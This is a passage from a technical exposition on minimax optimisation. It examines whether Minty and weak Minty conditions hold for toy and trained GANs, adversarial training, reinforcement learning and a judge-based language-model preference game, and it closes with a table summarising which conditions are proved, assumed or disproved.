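which is negative whenever w > 0 and θ ≠ σ. The same calculation rules out (−σ, 0). Every Minty solution is a saddle point, so this GAN has none. Zhao and colleagues prove that another toy GAN, with vectors as parameters, has no Minty solution either.

A weak Minty inequality does hold if θ ≥ 0. Since |F|² is at least (θ − σ)²(θ + σ)², and θ + σ is at least σ,

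−w(θ − σ)² ≥ −(W/σ²)|F|²,

so κ = W/σ². Without the restriction to θ ≥ 0 no κ works. At (−σ, w) with w > 0, the Minty expression is −4σ²w but |F|² is only 4σ²w², which is much smaller for small w.

Whether the constrained version of the weak Minty inequality holds also depends on the limits on θ and w. At θ = 0 and w = W, the generator outputs only zeros. This point is stationary because the discriminator is at its limit and the generator's gradient is zero, although θ = 0 is the generator's worst choice. The inequality fails there for every κ. Requiring θ ≥ σ/2 excludes this point, and the inequality then holds with κ equal to the larger of W/σ² and 1/(2σ). This κ is below 1/ρ = 1/(2W) whenever W < σ/√2, so the damped proximal method converges in this range.

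Other approaches also have trouble on the line θ = 0. Choudhury's relaxed Lipschitz condition fails there because the Jacobian has size 2|w| while the field has size σ² for every w. Without constraints, minimising the gap function described earlier amounts to consensus optimisation, a GAN training method that minimises |F|² and can stop where F is not zero. In the toy network this happens at θ = 0 when |w| > σ/√2, because |F|² has a local minimum in θ there and doesn't change with w. Zhao and colleagues added the ordinary gradient step back in to avoid such points when training a GAN on the MNIST digits.

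### What measurements on trained GANs show

The Jacobian of F can be measured on a real network. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) explains that if all its eigenvalues have positive real parts at a stationary point, training with infinitely small steps converges from nearby starting points. Large imaginary parts mean strong rotation.

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) trained two kinds of GAN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a mixture of two one-dimensional normal distributions. One was the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. The other was the original GAN with a modified generator loss, so the two players' losses aren't exact opposites and the problem isn't strictly minimax. At the best point of each run, they computed the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian and of each player's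 own Hessian.

The field was small at these points, and most eigenvalues had positive real parts, though some runs with similar image quality ended at points where some real parts were negative. Many eigenvalues also had large imaginary parts. The generator's Hessian always had a significant negative eigenvalue, so the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, not a minimum. For the original GAN on CIFAR-10, both players were at saddle points of their own losses.

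In a minimax problem, a negative eigenvalue in the generator's Hessian means that F isn't monotone there, and its size is a lower bound on ρ. It also means that the point can't be a Minty solution, since at a Minty solution θ would minimise f for the final discriminator. But a weak Minty inequality can still hold. For example, let

f(x, y) = −x²/4 + 2xy − y².

The minimiser's curvature is −1/2, so x = 0 maximises the objective over x when y = 0. GDA still converges to the origin for step sizes below 0.5, because the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are about 0.75 ± 1.56i. The origin is a weak Minty solution with κ = 1/6. The measured GANs have the same combination of wrong-signed curvature, strong rotation and local stability.

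*Generative Minimization Networks* (2021) repeated the measurements and found large imaginary parts and a generator at a saddle point. The sign of rotation disappeared when the GAN was trained by minimising a duality gap instead of by competition. The measurements were made at individual points, so they can rule out monotonicity but can't establish a global condition. The networks are also small by current standards.

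Dou and Li (2021), in *On the One-sided Convergence of Adam-type Algorithms*, tested the Minty inequality directly on Wasserstein GANs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with one hidden layer of 128 units per network. After training, they took the last iterate as z\* and computed ⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩ along the run. The generator's part of this inner product stayed positive, but the total did not. They explain that each generator needs a different discriminator to detect its errors, so the maximiser has no fixed discriminator to move towards.

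The negative total shows that the last iterate was not a Minty solution, but one may still exist. The positive generator part is also weak evidence, because the displacement from the last iterate is the sum of all later updates, so the inner product tends to be positive whenever successive gradients point in similar directions. The last iterate also need not be stationary. In their GAN runs with Adam, the generator's gradient shrank towards zero but the discriminator's stayed large, although the pictures looked good. Berard and colleagues found small gradients for both players, using different networks and a version of Adam with extragradient steps.

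Dou and Li then assume only the generator's half of the condition:

⟨∇ₓf(x, y), x − x\*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x and y.

Under this condition, with bounded iterates and gradients, they prove that an Adam-like extragradient method brings the generator's gradient down to ε in about d/ε² steps, where d is the number of variables. The discriminator's step size shrinks like 1/√k at step k. The one-sided condition isn't weaker than the Minty condition in general, though they call it much milder. For f = xy, the Minty expression is zero everywhere, while the one-sided expression y(x − x\*) changes sign with y. The one-sided condition makes x\* the best choice against every possible y, which is implausible for a generator. The experiment supports the condition only along the path of training.

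### Adversarial training

Grimmer and colleagues list adversarial training among the nonconvex-nonconcave applications. The limit on perturbation size already bounds Y, so only the classifier's weights need an extra bound. With smooth activations, the objective is then weakly convex-weakly concave by the same argument as for GANs. With ReLU activations, the loss can have upward kinks in the input, which rule out weak concavity.

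Even a linear classifier isn't concave for the attacker. Its logistic loss on an input u with label v = ±1 is log(1 + exp(−v⟨x, u + δ⟩)), which is convex in the perturbation δ, with curvature up to |x|²/4. But if δ has length at most r, the worst perturbation is known exactly, and the loss against it is

log(1 + exp(−v⟨x, u⟩ + r|x|)).

This is convex in x, so the problem is easy although f isn't concave in δ.

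For a neural network, neither player's problem has such a formula. A Minty solution would require a saddle point, meaning a fixed set of perturbed inputs on which the robust classifier is also the best ordinary classifier. Nothing guarantees that such a set exists. Gradient methods succeed on adversarial training in practice, but this does not show whether the condition holds.

### Reinforcement learning

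In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions in a sequence of states to collect rewards. The value of a state is the total reward from that state onward, with later rewards discounted. The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that follow. Grimmer and colleagues describe a minimax version in which one player seeks values that solve this equation and the other seeks states and actions where those values violate it.

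With one state, one action, reward 1 and discount factor 0.9, a version of this problem is

f(v, μ) = 0.1v + μ(1 − 0.1v), with μ ≥ 0.

The solution is v = 10 and μ = 1, which agrees with 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10. The function is linear in each variable, so the field is monotone. The same holds for any finite number of states and actions if v and μ are tables with one entry for each state or state-action pair. The bound on v needs no extra assumption, since no value can exceed the largest reward divided by 1 minus the discount factor.

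Large problems use neural networks instead of tables, and the objective is then no longer convex-concave in the network's weights. Liu and colleagues cite reinforcement learning as a source of smooth objectives, and smooth objectives are weakly convex-weakly concave.

Policy optimisation adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. It has only one player, but one can write it as a variational inequality. Alacaoglu and Kim report that a variation of the Minty condition with κ = 0 holds for it. One such inequality follows from an identity called the performance difference lemma. For a policy π, let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Let π\* be an optimal policy and d\*(s) the discounted share of time it spends in state s. Then

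Σₛ d\*(s) Σₐ Q(s, a)(π(a|s) − π\*(a|s)) = (1 − β)(cost of π − cost of π\*) ≥ 0,

where β is the discount factor. This is a Minty inequality, with Q as the field and each state weighted by how often the optimal policy visits it. The ordinary gradient weights states by how often the current policy visits them, so the plain Minty inequality doesn't follow. The proof also treats the probabilities as free variables, so it doesn't cover the weights of a network that computes them.

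### Language models and hidden convex-concave structure

Bernasconi and Castiglioni name alignment, the training of AI models to behave as people intend, as an application of minimax optimisation, and Bernasconi and colleagues name large language models. In one formulation, two models answer the same prompt and a judge compares the answers. Let π(a) and μ(b) be the probabilities that the minimiser answers a and the maximiser answers b. The payoff is

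Σ over a and b of π(a)μ(b)(P(b beats a) − 1/2).

The objective is bilinear in π and μ, so the field is monotone if the players choose the probabilities directly. Preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and the players' strategies can then cycle as they do on xy.

Models, however, compute a score for each answer, called a logit, and make the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. If each player's variables are one logit per answer, the game is 1/2-weakly convex-weakly concave, however many answers there are. The second derivative of the payoff along a unit vector v of logits is the average of r((v − v̄)² − Var v), where r is the payoff for each answer, which lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and v̄ is the average of v. Its absolute value is at most Var v, which is at most 1/2 because v is a unit vector. If the variables are instead the weights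 of a deep network, the modulus again depends on the depth and the bound on the weights.

A game like this has hidden convex-concave structure. Its objective is

f(x, y) = h(P(x), Q(y)),

where P and Q turn weights into outputs and h is convex-concave. The toy GAN is an example. In terms of the variance s = θ² it is w(σ² − s), which is bilinear.

By the chain rule, the gradient of f in x is Jᵀg, where J is the Jacobian of P and g is the gradient of h in the outputs. Suppose that |Jᵀg| ≥ c|g| for every g, with c > 0, and that the same holds for Q. If the field in the weights has size ε, the field in the outputs then has size at most ε/c, so every stationary point in the weights gives a saddle point of h. In the toy network, J = 2θ, so the property fails exactly at θ = 0, where the bad stationary point lies.

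Hidden structure doesn't make F monotone or provide a Minty solution, but it can supply a different quantity to track. Subtract (c/2)w² from the toy objective, which makes it strongly concave in w. The Minty expression at (σ, 0) is then w(cw − (θ − σ)²), which is still negative for small positive w. Now let

H = 2w² + θ² − σ² log θ².

When both players move continuously along −F, H changes at the rate −4cw², so it never increases. For θ > 0, H has its only minimum at the solution (σ, 0), and it becomes infinite as θ approaches 0, so every path that starts at a positive θ converges to the solution. When c = 0, H stays constant and the players circle the solution forever.

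This argument is hard to extend to language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, far more than any model has weights. The weights can't change all of these probabilities independently, so no positive c exists. The distributions that a network can represent also need not form a convex set, and a bilinear game on a nonconvex set may have no saddle point. For example, in matching pennies each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if they match while the other wins if they differ. This game has a saddle point only if the players can randomise.

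A player's gradient can also be small when its strategy is poor. Suppose there are two possible answers and the judge prefers the first with probability 1/2 + δ, where δ > 0. The payoff is δ(q − p), where p and q are the probabilities that the minimiser and the maximiser give the first answer. If p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and u = −20, the minimiser almost always gives the worse answer, but its gradient with respect to u is about 2 × 10⁻⁹·δ, so the point is nearly stationary for the minimiser by the usual measure.

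### Summary of the problems

In the table, "bounded" means that all the variables lie in a bounded set.

| Problem | Condition | Domain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC maximisation, linear classifier | monotone | everywhere | proved |
| AUC maximisation, smooth network | weakly convex, strongly concave | bounded | proved |
| Robust estimation | weakly convex-weakly concave, ρ = G²/4 | where the losses are G-Lipschitz | proved |
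| Wasserstein GAN, smooth activations | weakly convex-weakly concave | bounded | proved |
| | Minty | bounded | assumed; measurements on similar GANs count against it |
| Wasserstein GAN, ReLU activations | weakly convex-weakly concave | near the kinks | fails in a small example |
| Toy GAN | Minty | \|w\| ≤ W | disproved |
| | weak Minty | \|w\| ≤ W, θ ≥ σ/2 | proved |
| Adversarial training, smooth network | weakly convex-weakly concave | bounded | proved |
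| | Minty | bounded | assumed |
| Reinforcement learning, tables | monotone | everywhere | proved |
| Reinforcement learning, smooth networks | weakly convex-weakly concave | bounded | proved |
| Policy optimisation | Minty, with weighted states | tables of probabilities | proved |
| Language-model game | monotone | answer probabilities | proved |
| | weakly convex-weakly concave, ρ = 1/2 | one logit per answer | proved |
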